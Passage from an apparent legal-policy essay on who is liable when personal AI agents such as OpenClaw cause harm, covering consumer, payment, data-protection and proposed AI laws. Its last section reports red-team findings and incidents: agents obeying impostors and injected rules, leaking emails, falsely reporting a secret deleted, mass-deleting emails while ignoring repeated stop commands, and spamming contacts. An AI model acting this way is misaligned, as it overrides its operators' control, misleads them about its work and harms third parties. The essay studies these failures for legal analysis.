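That argument works only if the FTC has authority over the defendant. Its authority over corporations covers those that operate for their own profit or their members' profit, which excludes most genuine non-profits. In *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999), the Supreme Court let the agency pursue a non-profit because it gave substantial economic benefits to its members, who were dentists practicing for profit. The OpenClaw Foundation would be in a similar position only if it worked largely for the commercial benefit of member companies.

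The Act also covers "persons", whether or not they seek a profit, so its wording could leave an individual programmer who publishes agent software more exposed to enforcement than a foundation that publishes the same code. In practice, the FTC would have little reason to pursue an unpaid programmer, and a deception case against OpenClaw would be difficult because its documentation describes the dangers openly. A host that advertised the same software as safe would be a much easier target.

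An unfairness case can also protect people who never dealt with the defendant. In *FTC v. Accusearch* (2009), an appeals court upheld a ruling against a website that sold confidential telephone records, although the people it harmed were not its customers. The FTC could similarly argue that a commercial host's unsafe defaults are unfair to strangers, because someone whose booking disappears can't avoid the injury by changing a setting on another person's computer.

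But the stranger can't bring that case, because only the FTC can enforce the Act. Since a Supreme Court decision in 2021, the agency usually has to go through its own administrative process before it can seek refunds. State consumer laws often allow private claims, though many require a commercial transaction or a loss of money or property.

The EU's ban on unfair practices is similarly limited to traders. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a proposal to replace the current directive, describes that directive as a "general safety net" that covers all types of traders. Volunteers and private operators are usually not traders. In a 2018 case about a Bulgarian woman with eight online advertisements, the EU's highest court ruled that selling several things online didn't by itself make someone a trader. National courts must consider factors such as regularity, organisation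 and the pursuit of profit. An operator whose agent buys and resells goods all night could well become a trader under that test, and would then owe buyers the same duties as a shop.

Recent official guidance also concentrates on businesses. In Britain, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, published in March 2026 by the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), tells businesses that they are responsible for an agent in the same way as for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. The CMA expects businesses to test agents before use, keep a person checking their decisions and correct problems quickly. It can fine a business up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover. A self-employed plumber who connects OpenClaw to the firm's inbox would have to follow this guidance, but not when using the same agent to book a holiday.

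CMS's *AI shopping agents*, an undated law firm analysis, called it "uncertain and untested" how British consumer law applies to shopping agents. The CMA has since resolved much of that uncertainty for businesses that deploy agents, but not for individuals who use agents to deal with businesses. In Australia, a 2025 Treasury review found that consumer law could largely cope with AI. The main official advice on the gym case later came from the country's signals intelligence agency and concerned security.

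### Whether an agent's purchase binds the operator

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every US state except New York has adopted in some form, covers contracts made by software. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that acts without a person reviewing each step. Under section 14, two such programs can form a contract even if no individual "was aware of or reviewed" what they did. A program can also form a contract with a person.

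The official comments treat the program as a tool and make whoever uses it generally responsible for the results. The drafters considered that AI might one day let programs act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and left courts to interpret the definition to fit that change. This is probably the best evidence that general law can cover these agents.

Section 14 prevents a party from escaping a contract merely because no human was involved, but it leaves other questions, including the effect of a mistake, to ordinary contract law. In the United States, a buyer who made a serious mistake can sometimes cancel if the seller caused it or had reason to know of it, or if enforcing the deal would be unconscionable. An order for 900 coffee machines from a private address might give a shop reason to suspect a mistake, but an order for one expensive machine would not.

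Singapore's highest court dealt with mistakes by software in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). After a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange, automated programs completed trades at about 250 times the market price. The company running the exchange reversed the trades, which the court held it had no right to do. The mistake would have mattered only if the other side had known about it, and because a program has no knowledge of its own, the judges looked at what its programmer had known and believed. The programs in that case followed fixed rules, so the programmer's beliefs were a sensible guide. An OpenClaw operator did not program the model and may have no idea how it will respond to an unusual price, so the operator's beliefs would be a weaker guide.

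The Act's rule about errors doesn't protect the operator in this situation. It sometimes lets an individual cancel after making a mistake when dealing with somebody else's program, provided the program gave no chance to correct the error and the individual acts promptly. Here the operator's own program made the error, and most online shops give a chance to correct errors by showing a page for checking the order.

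Consumer law may also not cover deals that an agent makes for someone's business. Sebastian Heyneman's agent agreed to a sponsorship in Davos for 24,000 Swiss francs. American law would not necessarily govern that agreement, and he would have had trouble even under a European consumer statute, because someone who sponsors an event to promote a business is not acting as a consumer.

### An unwanted purchase for 900 dollars

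Suppose an operator gives an agent a debit card number and asks for a coffee machine costing less than $200. The agent misreads the instruction and orders one for $900 from an honest shop. Under section 14 the shop probably has a valid contract, since it received a normal order and had no reason to suspect a mistake. Unless the shop accepts returns, the operator can only try to recover the money through the bank.

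Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, limits American consumers' losses from unauthorised debit card payments and bank transfers. Chan Robles' *12 C.F.R. PART 205*, an online copy of an earlier version of the rule, defines an unauthorised transfer as one that "a person other than the consumer" initiates without actual authority and that brings the consumer no benefit. The definition excludes transfers by anyone the consumer gave an "access device", such as a card or code, until the consumer tells the bank that this person is no longer authorised. The official commentary applies this exclusion even when a relative or co-worker goes beyond what the consumer allowed.

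Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes the bank's position as largely settled. Customers who share their card or login details with a person or an AI generally bear the losses, unless they had already told the bank they were withdrawing permission or the bank failed to follow its own security procedures. The Consumer Bankers Association, an American trade group, however, calls the application of existing protections to agents uncertain. As of November 2026, Chargeflow had found no guidance on agents from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which administers the rule.

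The doubt comes from the word "person", which Regulation E defines as a human being or an organisation, and an OpenClaw agent is neither. But the operator with the coffee machine loses the $900 either way. If a court treats the agent like a person, the operator must pay because they gave it the card. If a court treats it as a tool, the operator used it to make the purchase, and no other person was involved.

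The answer changes with the facts, and in some cases the contract and the refund have to be worked out separately.

| What happened | Does the shop have a contract with the operator? | Must the bank refund the $900? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent overspends at an honest shop | Probably | No |
| The operator tells the bank to stop the agent's payments, and the agent then buys the machine | Probably, because the shop knew nothing about it | Yes if the agent counts as a person and the operator doesn't keep the machine; otherwise unclear |
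| A malicious skill copies the card number, and a thief uses it | No | Yes, except for at most $50 if the operator reports the theft promptly |
| Hidden text on a scammer's website makes the agent buy from the scammer | The operator can cancel for fraud | Unsettled |

In the stolen-card example, the operator would get back at least $850. The cap on the operator's loss can rise to $500 if the operator takes more than two business days to report the theft after learning of it. If the operator still hasn't reported it more than 60 days after the bank sends the statement, there may be no cap on losses from later transfers.

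The prompt injection is harder. The bank could answer that the operator gave the card to the agent and the agent made the payment. The operator could answer that the scammer really initiated it, without authority. Consumer advocates would prefer the operator's answer, since Regulation E doesn't let banks increase a customer's liability because the customer was careless. But Dickinson Bradshaw's *New Reg E Liability* (2026) warns that banks may unwittingly pay for the mistakes of shopping agents. A bank will resist covering losses caused by software that it didn't choose and couldn't inspect.

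Credit cards come under a different rule, Regulation Z, which normally limits a cardholder's loss from unauthorised use to $50. That limit is no more helpful in the coffee machine case, because use is authorised if the card's user had actual, implied or apparent authority. An operator who typed the card number into the agent's settings will struggle to show that the agent had none.

Visa's rules of 24 October 2026, as Chargeflow describes them, make the cardholder responsible for anything an "Agentic Payment Provider" does. They also require the provider to follow the cardholder's criteria and keep order confirmations available for at least 120 days. An OpenClaw agent that fills in an ordinary checkout form would probably not be part of that scheme, so its operator would lack the scheme's records and controls.

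Goodwin thinks the greater legal risk lies in disputes between customers and the platforms that start payments for them. An operator who runs OpenClaw at home has no such platform to dispute a payment with, unlike a customer of a commercial shopping agent. The operator can turn only to the shop, the bank and the model supplier, and the supplier's terms make its customers responsible for what the agent does.

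### The same purchase in Europe

In the EU, a payment is authorised only if the customer consented to it in the way agreed with the bank. The bank must refund an unauthorised payment, and the customer bears at most €50 of the loss unless they acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. The bank cannot prove consent merely by showing that someone used the right credentials.

For a €900 online purchase, the bank would normally also require two independent checks, such as a password and an approval on the operator's phone that shows the amount and the shop. An operator who expected to pay less than €200 would see the mistake and could refuse. Refusing the payment works better than arguing about a refund afterwards, but this protection fails if the agent can read the confirmation codes in the operator's messages or approve the payment itself. The bank would then argue that the operator was grossly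 negligent in giving the agent access to both checks, and if the bank won, the operator would lose the whole €900.

British rules are similar. According to Chargeflow, the open question there is whether the consent a customer gave the agent covered a particular purchase. The Treasury's consultation on the subject closed on 6 October 2026, and it had not published a response by mid-November.

European consumers can also normally return goods bought online within 14 days without giving a reason, so the operator could send the coffee machine back and pay only the postage. The right doesn't cover hotel rooms for particular dates, concert tickets or goods made to order, so an operator whose agent books a hotel in Vienna for the wrong weekend may have to pay for the room. The United States has no general equivalent for online purchases.

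### Personal data and the MoltMatch profiles

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) doesn't apply to a private person's "purely personal or household activity". Without this exemption, people would have to study data protection law just to keep an address book. The exemption also covers much of what personal agents do. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a summary of recent conversations and a list of things to do. To produce these, the agent may send friends' private messages to a model supplier and keep a record of them on disk. The friends agreed to neither, but they probably have no GDPR claim against the operator.

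The exemption doesn't cover companies that provide the means for personal use. A model supplier or commercial host must still protect the friends' data, and the friends can ask what it holds and, in many cases, have it deleted. The exemption also ends when the use becomes commercial. A freelancer who has an agent research potential clients needs a legal basis for collecting their details, must usually tell them about it, and needs a suitable contract with any company that processes the data on the freelancer's behalf. Volunteer maintainers have none of these duties if they never receive the data, because publishing a program doesn't make them responsible for what other people process with it.

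Two incidents on MoltMatch, an experimental dating site where AI agents create profiles and look for partners for humans, are better tests of the exemption. In February 2026 Jack Luo, a computer science student, said he had set up an OpenClaw agent to explore what it could do and to join platforms for agents. He later found that, without being told to, it had made him a MoltMatch profile and was screening possible matches. He said the profile didn't represent him authentically. The news agency AFP also found a profile that used photographs of a Malaysian model without her consent.

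The GDPR would not necessarily apply to either incident, but suppose everyone involved had been in the EU. Luo would be both the operator and the person whose data the agent disclosed, so he could usefully claim only against MoltMatch. Dating profiles often reveal a person's sexual orientation or sex life, and a site generally needs explicit consent to process such information. Consent has to be a specific and informed indication of what the person wants, and a form that an agent filled in without being told to is poor evidence of that.

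MoltMatch could reply that Luo had sent his agent to look for platforms of this kind, and that the site could not have known he didn't mean this one. This might reduce any compensation, but consent to exploring agent platforms is very different from explicit consent to a public dating profile. Luo should at least be able to have the profile deleted.

The model in the photographs has a stronger case, and against more people. The household exemption would not protect whoever ran the account that used them. *Lindqvist* (2003) concerned a Swedish church volunteer who had written about fellow parishioners on a home page. The EU's highest court ruled that the exemption didn't cover publishing personal data to an indefinite number of people on the internet. A dating profile visible to anyone who signs up is hard to distinguish from that home page.

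If an agent chose the photographs by itself, its operator could argue that the agent, not the operator, decided how and why to use the photographs, and that the operator was therefore not the "controller" whom the GDPR makes responsible. Accepting that argument would reward operators for paying less attention to their agents, and a court might answer that the operator chose the agent, its general purpose and its freedom to publish. No decision has settled this question for personal agents.

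The claim against the site is clearer. In *Russmedia*, decided in December 2025, someone had used a woman's photographs and phone number in a false online advertisement for sexual services. The EU's highest court held that the marketplace was itself a controller of the data. Before publishing advertisements, it had to identify those containing sensitive data and check that the advertiser was the person shown or had that person's consent. A court could apply similar reasoning to MoltMatch. The site invited programs to write the profiles, so it would have some difficulty explaining how it verified consent.

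The GDPR also lets people claim compensation for distress, whereas the EU's product liability rules exclude invasion of privacy by itself. The claimant must prove actual harm, but it need not be serious. Someone in Scott Shambaugh's position in Europe could use the GDPR against the operator of the MJ Rathbun agent, since the agent's blog was public. The operator might invoke the rules that protect journalism and free expression.

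The protection is much weaker elsewhere. The United States has no general federal privacy statute, and California's applies mainly to businesses with revenue or data above certain thresholds. Since June 2025 Australians have been able to sue for serious invasions of privacy, including those by private individuals. But the invasion must be intentional or reckless, so an operator who simply failed to watch an agent might not be liable.

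### Where the coverage ends

Consumer, payment and data law works best when a business sells the agent, takes the payment or publishes the profile. It offers the least protection when a private person runs free software at home and the agent harms someone else without taking money from a bank account or misusing personal data. If such an agent deletes a neighbour's files from a shared folder, the neighbour has no consumer contract with the operator and there is no business for the FTC to pursue, so the neighbour would have to prove negligence.

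Defenders of this view can fairly say that legislators intended this result. Legislators exempted private people from the duties of a shop or a bank because those duties are expensive and most private people do little damage, and they left the remaining cases to ordinary negligence law. That made sense when a private person could write only so many messages or open so many accounts in an evening. An agent like MJ Rathbun can run day and night, so its operator can deal with as many strangers as a small business does while legally remaining a private individual.

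The European Commission's proposal of November 2026 for a Digital Fairness Act includes rules for agents that make contracts. According to Dolejš, in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, these rules would bind traders who offer such agents to consumers. They would normally not apply to the volunteer who writes the software or the person who runs it at home.

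## The view that agents need new legislation

Like the proposed Digital Fairness Act, laws written specifically for AI tend not to cover volunteers who write agent software or private individuals who run it. Most of these laws apply either to the few companies that train the largest models or to organisations that use AI in sensitive work such as hiring. OpenClaw's maintainers don't train a model, and someone who uses an agent to book gym classes isn't running a business. Supporters of new legislation argue that lawmakers set the scope of these laws before anyone could download an agent, connect it to an email account and leave it working overnight.

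The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) argues that agents pose some risks more starkly than ordinary software has, because they have open-ended abilities and make their own decisions in unpredictable settings. It cites OpenAI's experimental agent Operator, which reportedly spent someone's money without authorisation.

Courts could deal with such cases one at a time, but only after somebody sues, and few people will sue over a cancelled booking. A legislature can decide in advance who pays, and it can do things a judge can't, such as requiring operators to carry insurance.

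### Two exclusions in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts duties on "providers", who develop and supply AI systems, and on "deployers", who use them. Under Article 3, someone who uses a system in a "personal non-professional activity" is not a deployer. That exclusion covers Andrew's use of an agent for his gym classes, but not a freelancer's use of one to answer clients.

The exclusion can produce odd results. A deployer that publishes AI-written text to inform the public about matters of public interest must label it, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. A magazine that let an agent post unreviewed articles about open-source software would arguably have to label them. MJ Rathbun's operator, who did much the same as a private "social experiment", probably wouldn't have to, even in the EU.

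Article 2(12) of the EU AI Act exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, except for high-risk systems, prohibited practices and certain transparency duties. The most relevant exception for OpenClaw, whose agents message strangers, is the duty to design AI systems so that people interacting with them know they are dealing with AI. This duty applies to providers. Unpaid maintainers have a good argument that it doesn't apply to them, because giving software away outside any commercial activity doesn't count as placing it on the market under the Act. A business that used OpenClaw to screen job applicants, a high-risk use, would take on the provider's duties because it had changed the software's purpose.

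The European Commission proposed amendments to the AI Act in November 2025, and negotiators agreed on a version in May 2026. The changes mainly postpone the duties for high-risk systems, and the Commission's proposal did not change either exclusion. Narrowing the exclusions would not by itself compensate anyone, because authorities enforce the Act through fines and it gives injured people no right to damages.

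### State laws on frontier models

California, New York and Illinois have laws on frontier models, the most powerful AI models. California's law, SB 53, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heaviest duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. OpenClaw connects to such models but does not train one, so the laws cover neither its maintainers nor its operators.

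The reporting thresholds are also high. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, developers in all three states must report only "critical safety incidents". These are events that cause more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage, or that involve deception by a model that materially increases catastrophic risk. California's definition also includes losing control of a frontier model if someone is hurt or killed. OpenAI probably had no legal duty to disclose even its agents' attack on Hugging Face, and smaller harms, such as a cancelled gym booking, fall far below the threshold.

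New York amended its law in early 2026 to follow California's more closely, but the amendment didn't extend the law to agent software. Illinois will require model developers to undergo annual outside audits from 2028. Lowering the thresholds would give officials more warning about dangerous models, but the person who lost a booking would have nobody new to claim compensation from.

### The Hawley-Murphy bill

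In autumn 2026, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act. The bill would make operators and developers of agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). It would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which is poorly suited to break-ins that nobody intended.

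Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, argued to the Senate for closing that gap. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, quotes him as saying that if "OpenAI employee" replaced "AI agent" in the reports on the Hugging Face attack, they would read like an indictment with a confession attached.

*AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026) describes two new kinds of liability. An operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss. A developer would be liable for failing to implement reasonable safeguards despite knowing, or having reason to know, what the system could do. Both the federal government and state attorneys general could bring cases, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026).

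These accounts mention no minimum size for an operator or developer. The bill could therefore cover home operators and hobbyist maintainers, unless its definitions are narrower than the accounts suggest. OpenClaw's maintainers would be at some risk, because they know what their agents can do and ship them with approvals turned off. A volunteer might then face criminal charges over a default setting, although the senators' statements are about technology companies and their executives.

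Whether an operator is guilty depends largely on what "knowingly" means. Andrew knew he was running an agent, but apparently didn't know it would cancel a stranger's place. If he had left it running afterwards and it had done this again, he would be much easier to convict. "Recklessly" is also hard to apply to an agent, because recklessness normally means that a person ignored a risk they were aware of, and a program isn't a person. A court would probably have to ask what risk the operator had ignored.

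Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, told Johnson that only the first company whose agents did this could say it hadn't known they might. That argument works well for a company that tests its own models every day. It is harder to apply to a home operator, who may have read that some agents hack websites but have no reason to think theirs will.

A private claimant could face another obstacle, because a civil claim under the current Act usually requires a loss of at least $5,000 in a year or one of a few special kinds of harm. If the bill keeps those limits, the gym member couldn't sue. A patient who lost their place in a surgery queue might be able to, because interference with medical care is one of the special harms. The bill wouldn't help Scott Shambaugh, since the agent that attacked him didn't hack anything.

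Leonard Bailey, a former head of a cybersecurity unit at the Department of Justice, doubts that amending the Act would solve the problem, because laws of this kind are supposed to be technology-neutral. His concern is reasonable for a statute written around "AI agents", since the meaning of that term may well change before the first case goes to trial.

### The AI LEAD Act and the volunteer

The *AI LEAD Act*, an older bill that doesn't mention agents of this kind, would change the most for OpenClaw. U.S. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced it in September 2025 to create a federal product liability law for AI. Its findings refer to teenagers who died after using a chatbot, so its drafters were presumably thinking about companies, but its definitions are much wider than that.

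A "developer" is any person who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies an AI system, for their own use or someone else's. A "person" can be an individual or an unincorporated association. Free software is not exempt, and strict liability covers products that are defective when sold or distributed, so giving the program away would probably not avoid liability. Hobbyist maintainers, whom the EU's Product Liability Directive excludes, would be strictly liable in the United States.

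The bill also covers more kinds of harm than the directive, including financial and reputational injury. Shambaugh could therefore try to sue OpenClaw's maintainers over the article, if he could prove that the software was defective and that the defect caused the harm. The maintainers might not be able to rely on the "as is" licence, because terms that unreasonably limit liability are unenforceable under the bill.

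OpenClaw's permissive licence might even increase its maintainers' liability. Developers aren't strictly liable for harm caused solely by a "substantial modification", but a change counts as one only if the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated it. OpenClaw's licence lets anyone change anything, so a claimant could argue that the maintainers authorised every altered copy in advance.

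The bill counts home operators as "deployers", a term that expressly includes people using AI for personal purposes. Deployers are normally liable only if they substantially modify the product or intentionally misuse it. Using it as the developer intended is neither, so an operator who accepts OpenClaw's defaults, however carelessly, could escape the bill's main rule for deployers. That operator might still face an ordinary negligence claim, because the bill overrides state law only where the two conflict.

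Section 302 could then make the deployer liable again, to the same extent as the developer would have been, if the developer is insolvent, outside the court's reach or otherwise unable to answer for the harm.

Suppose an agent deletes a patient's place in a surgery queue, and a court finds that OpenClaw's lack of approval prompts was a defect. Because the maintainers are volunteers who can't pay, the operator could owe the full damages for a design they didn't write, even if they had chosen their own settings carefully. Their right to recover the money from the maintainers would be of no use. The operator's best argument would be that Anthropic also developed part of the system and can pay, but the court would have to decide whether the maker of the model is liable for a defect in someone else's program.

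Section 302 makes sense when a shop sells a chatbot from a bankrupt foreign company, because the shop chose its supplier and made a profit. It makes much less sense for a person using free software at home, although the patient would at least have someone to claim from.

Title IV of the U.S. Senate bill *To establish legal standards for advanced artificial intelligence products* (2025) would require foreign developers to appoint a representative living permanently in the United States before making a product available there. That would be an odd requirement for an Austrian publishing a weekend project on GitHub. The bill would also apply to lawsuits over harm that happened before it became law, so it could cover existing releases.

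### A bill about personal agents

Senator Mark Warner introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) on 21 July, and the Senate referred it to its commerce committee. The bill covers consumers' own agents and is mainly meant to promote competition. It would require online platforms with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers to let people use agents of their choice. Amazon, for example, could not insist that customers use its own assistant.

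The June U.S. Senate discussion draft defines the "provider" of an agent to include a user who runs one only for themselves. That user would have to register with the FTC before the agent could use a platform's special interface. The agent would have to protect the user's data, avoid foreseeable harm to the user, follow the user's directions and record its actions.

These duties suit a company serving customers, but someone running an agent at home would mostly owe them to themselves. Strangers get little protection beyond a general duty to act with ordinary care, which only the FTC could enforce. The Melbourne gym is far too small to count as a covered platform.

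The OpenClaw Foundation might be a provider too, since the term covers any entity that "offers" agents. But the FTC normally can't regulate genuine non-profits, and the draft's attempt to fix this looks unfinished. One heading refers to non-profit organisations and common carriers, but the text below it extends the FTC's powers only to common carriers.

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the bill as introduced doesn't address agents that control a user's browser and act as the user. OpenClaw can do this, so an operator might avoid the registration system by not using the special interface. The firm also notes that the bill doesn't set out who bears the loss when an agent with valid credentials does something its user never authorised. The bill would set up a group of agencies to propose ways of preventing fraud, misuse and mistakes by agents, but only to protect businesses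 and the government from harm.

Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers University, thinks the technology for enforcing such a law doesn't exist yet. In *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (2026), she argues that nobody can yet produce a reliable record of why an agent acted, or easily tell whether an agent was disloyal or just guessed wrong about what the user wanted. This is a stronger objection to the duty of loyalty than to the record-keeping rule, because the draft requires only records of what the agent did.

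The Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns on AI risks, has a model bill that would impose strict liability for catastrophic harm, but only on developers of frontier models. Representative Lori Trahan has released a draft that would make developers liable even if they had taken reasonable care. Its effect on volunteers would depend on who counts as a developer.

| Law or proposal | Hobbyist maintainer | Home operator |
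|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Mostly exempt | Exempt for personal use |
| California, New York and Illinois frontier laws | Not covered | Not covered |
| Hawley-Murphy bill, as reported | Possibly, for lacking reasonable safeguards | Possibly, for knowingly running a harmful agent |
| AI LEAD Act | Yes, with strict liability | Yes, mainly if the developer can't answer for the harm |
| AI AGENT Act, June draft | Possibly, if "offering" an agent | Yes, when using a large platform's special interface |
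| Future of Life Institute's model bill | No | No |

The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any of the federal bills it hasn't passed by then will lapse. Their sponsors can reintroduce them, which would be a good opportunity to decide whether to cover volunteers.

### The White House's preference for lawsuits

The Trump administration would rather rely on existing liability law than write new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate," according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026), which summarizes a Bloomberg report from October. David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, agrees. Hawley's support for regulation puts him at odds with the White House and much of his own party, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for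 'rogue' AI agents* (2026).

There is a serious argument for the administration's position. A judge can consider what a particular operator knew and which settings a particular maintainer chose, while a legislature has to write a general definition that may not fit every case. The AI LEAD Act, for example, was prompted by chatbot companies but would impose strict liability on unpaid programmers. OpenClaw also became very popular within about three months of its first release, faster than most legislatures can hold a hearing and draft a bill.

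But Bessent's principle works best when the creator is a company with money. The creators of free agent software may be volunteers who have a strong defence and little money to pay damages. If "creator" means the model supplier, the claimant has to show that the model caused the harm, rather than the software or the operator's settings. Stanciuc reports that even in commercial cases it is unclear whether the builder of a model or the business using it is responsible.

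Critics also doubt that existing law covers agents acting on their own. Stanciuc quotes Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, on agents whose conduct would be criminal in a person: "And yet no one could be liable under current law." His argument is most convincing for criminal law, but he also told MIT Technology Review that there were plausible grounds for a negligence claim against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, because the company could have used a stronger sandbox and monitored its agents more closely.

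Lawsuits can make AI safe only if people can afford to file them. Hugging Face decided not to sue. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, cited a lack of resources and instead asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power. If a well-known technology company finds a lawsuit too expensive, the member of a Melbourne gym is unlikely to bring one.

The administration has relied on more than lawsuits. On 9 October its new Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents and repair any harm, and warned that a "failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". Mills also mentions a June executive order directing the Department of Justice to prioritise cases in which people use agents to access data unlawfully. But the Force's warning was addressed to companies, and prioritising cases doesn't help prosecutors who can't prove that anyone intended the crime.

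### China's restrictions and Singapore's guidance

China acted quickly, but mainly to protect its own institutions. In March 2026 the authorities restricted the use of OpenClaw in government agencies, state-owned companies and banks, citing risks such as leaked and deleted data. Around the same time, local governments in several technology and manufacturing centres announced measures to build an industry around the software. Shenzhen's Longgang district, for example, proposed subsidies for businesses working with it.

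These policies are largely compatible. A bank can keep an experimental program off its office computers while a start-up builds products with it. Restricting where people use an agent also avoids having to prove fault after an accident. But the restrictions don't help a stranger harmed by an agent on somebody's home computer. China's 2023 rules on generative AI leave a similar gap because they apply to services offered to the public. They could cover a company that sells a hosted agent, but not someone running one privately.

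Singapore has so far relied on advice. In May 2026 its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) applied the country's voluntary framework for AI agents to OpenClaw. IMDA's *Case Study* (2026) lists safety practices that users "can consider adopting", with no penalty for ignoring them. It also urges users to decide deliberately about the risks instead of overlooking the default settings. IMDA leaves most of the work to operators by telling them to add the protections that OpenClaw lacks.

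Voluntary guidance can still matter in court. A claimant in Singapore could use the case study to show that a reasonable operator would have known about the danger and how to reduce it. The operator could answer that "can consider" describes an option, not a minimum standard, and that IMDA expects stronger safeguards from businesses than from people experimenting at home. The guidance is therefore better evidence that a harm was foreseeable than that a particular precaution was required. IMDA was also able to publish it quickly, less than six months after OpenClaw's first release.

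## Can the person running an agent foresee and stop what it does?

Singapore's guidance and any rule that makes careless operators pay damages both rely on operators to make OpenClaw safe. They prevent harm only if operators can reduce it by taking care. If a careful operator's agent misbehaved as often as a careless operator's, blaming either of them for an accident would be unfair, and the threat of a lawsuit would not prevent accidents. The case for holding maintainers and model suppliers responsible would then be much stronger.

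An operator can prevent harm by predicting it or by noticing it in time to stop it. Evidence from 2026 suggests that operators are poor at both once an agent is running. They can do much more before the agent starts, by limiting what it can access.

### A two-week experiment with six agents

*Agents of Chaos*, a February 2026 paper by Natalie Shapira of Northeastern University and colleagues, describes a two-week test in which twenty AI researchers tried to break six OpenClaw agents. Each agent ran on its own virtual machine, with an email account, long-term memory and access to Discord. It could run any command on its machine and rewrite its own instructions. Four agents used Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model. The other two, Doug and Mira, used Claude Opus 4.6, the model that Willison linked to the gym case. The paper presents eleven case studies from the test.

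Many of the failures happened because agents obeyed people other than their owner, the paper's term for the operator. The agents ran commands and moved files for almost anyone if the request didn't look harmful. One agent, Ash, gave a researcher a list of 124 emails and the full text of nine, none of which concerned that researcher. Another, Jarvis, refused to reveal a Social Security number when asked for it directly, but then handed over the whole email containing it, along with bank and medical details.

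Impersonating the owner also worked. Ash recognized that a researcher was posing as its owner in an existing chat, but accepted the same person as its owner in a new one. It then deleted its own files and gave the impostor administrative access. In a later test, another impostor persuaded it to email a defamatory accusation to its entire contact list. Ash also agreed to follow rules in a document that a researcher could edit. After some edits, it removed people from the chat server and tried to get other agents to shut down.

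In other cases nobody stole anything, but the owner still lost out. Two agents that a researcher had told to reply to each other continued for at least nine days. Large attachments filled an owner's mail server until it stopped working, and the agents never mentioned the problem. When a researcher complained that Ash had published people's names, Ash kept offering bigger concessions and eventually promised to leave the server, until its owner told it to stay. Kimi's supplier cut off answers on politically sensitive subjects with an "unknown error". (The eleventh case was a success, in which Doug taught Mira to download research papers.)

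Some agents also reported work that they hadn't done. A researcher asked Ash to delete an email containing a secret, but Ash had no tool for deleting emails. It proposed resetting its whole email program instead, asked the researcher rather than its owner for confirmation, and went ahead. It then reported that the secret was gone, although the owner could still see the email on the provider's website. The owner found out about the reset after losing the mail setup.

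The agents resisted in five further cases. They rejected malicious instructions in several disguises and refused to send an email with a forged sender. Jarvis, which had leaked the emails, refused to alter them. Doug and Mira both dismissed a message claiming that an impostor had taken over their owner's accounts, although they checked the claim by messaging the account the impostor had supposedly taken over. In the last case, Doug refused a researcher's request to move a file, but Mira carried out the same request. The two agents had the same owner, software and model, so the owner could not have predicted what one would do by watching the other.

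The study is exploratory and gives no failure rates. The researchers were trying to cause failures, needed to cause one only once to report it, and didn't record every unsuccessful attempt. They also gave the agents an unusual amount of freedom. When left alone, the agents rarely took the initiative and usually asked for instructions, even when their owners had told them to act independently. An operator who has read the paper can't call these failures unforeseeable, but still doesn't know how often to expect them.

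Owners could have avoided many of the failures by not letting anyone else message their agents. It is reasonable to ask this of an operator, but it doesn't work for an agent that handles email, because anyone can email it.

### Two operators who lost control

Neither of the best-known accidents at home involved an attacker. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) calls this kind of failure "harmful misoperation", in which an agent turns a vague or incomplete request into an irreversible action that the user never intended.

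Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, started using OpenClaw at the end of January 2026 to send himself a news digest every morning. He then gave it access to iMessage, Apple's messaging service. *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents*, a Bloomberg story republished by The Star, reports that the agent sent more than 500 messages to him and his wife and spammed random contacts. "I realised it wasn't buggy. It was dangerous," Boyd said. He has since changed the code in his copy to make it safer.

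Steinberger told Bloomberg that the main security breaches came from users who hadn't read the guidelines, and that the project was for "tech savvy people that know what they are doing". Boyd writes software for a living and could patch the program himself, so he fits that description better than most operators. His account doesn't explain why the agent sent the messages, so it's hard to say whether reading more would have helped, though a limit of ten messages an hour would have helped whatever the cause.

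Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, had an even better idea of what could go wrong. She asked her agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and added, "don't action until I tell you to." This had worked on a small test inbox, but on her real inbox the agent began deleting messages in bulk. Screenshots that Willison reposted show her asking at 6:00 pm what was going on, then telling it to stop at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 while it carried on. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote. She had to run to the computer to end it. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an AI-generated summary, reports the loss of hundreds of emails.

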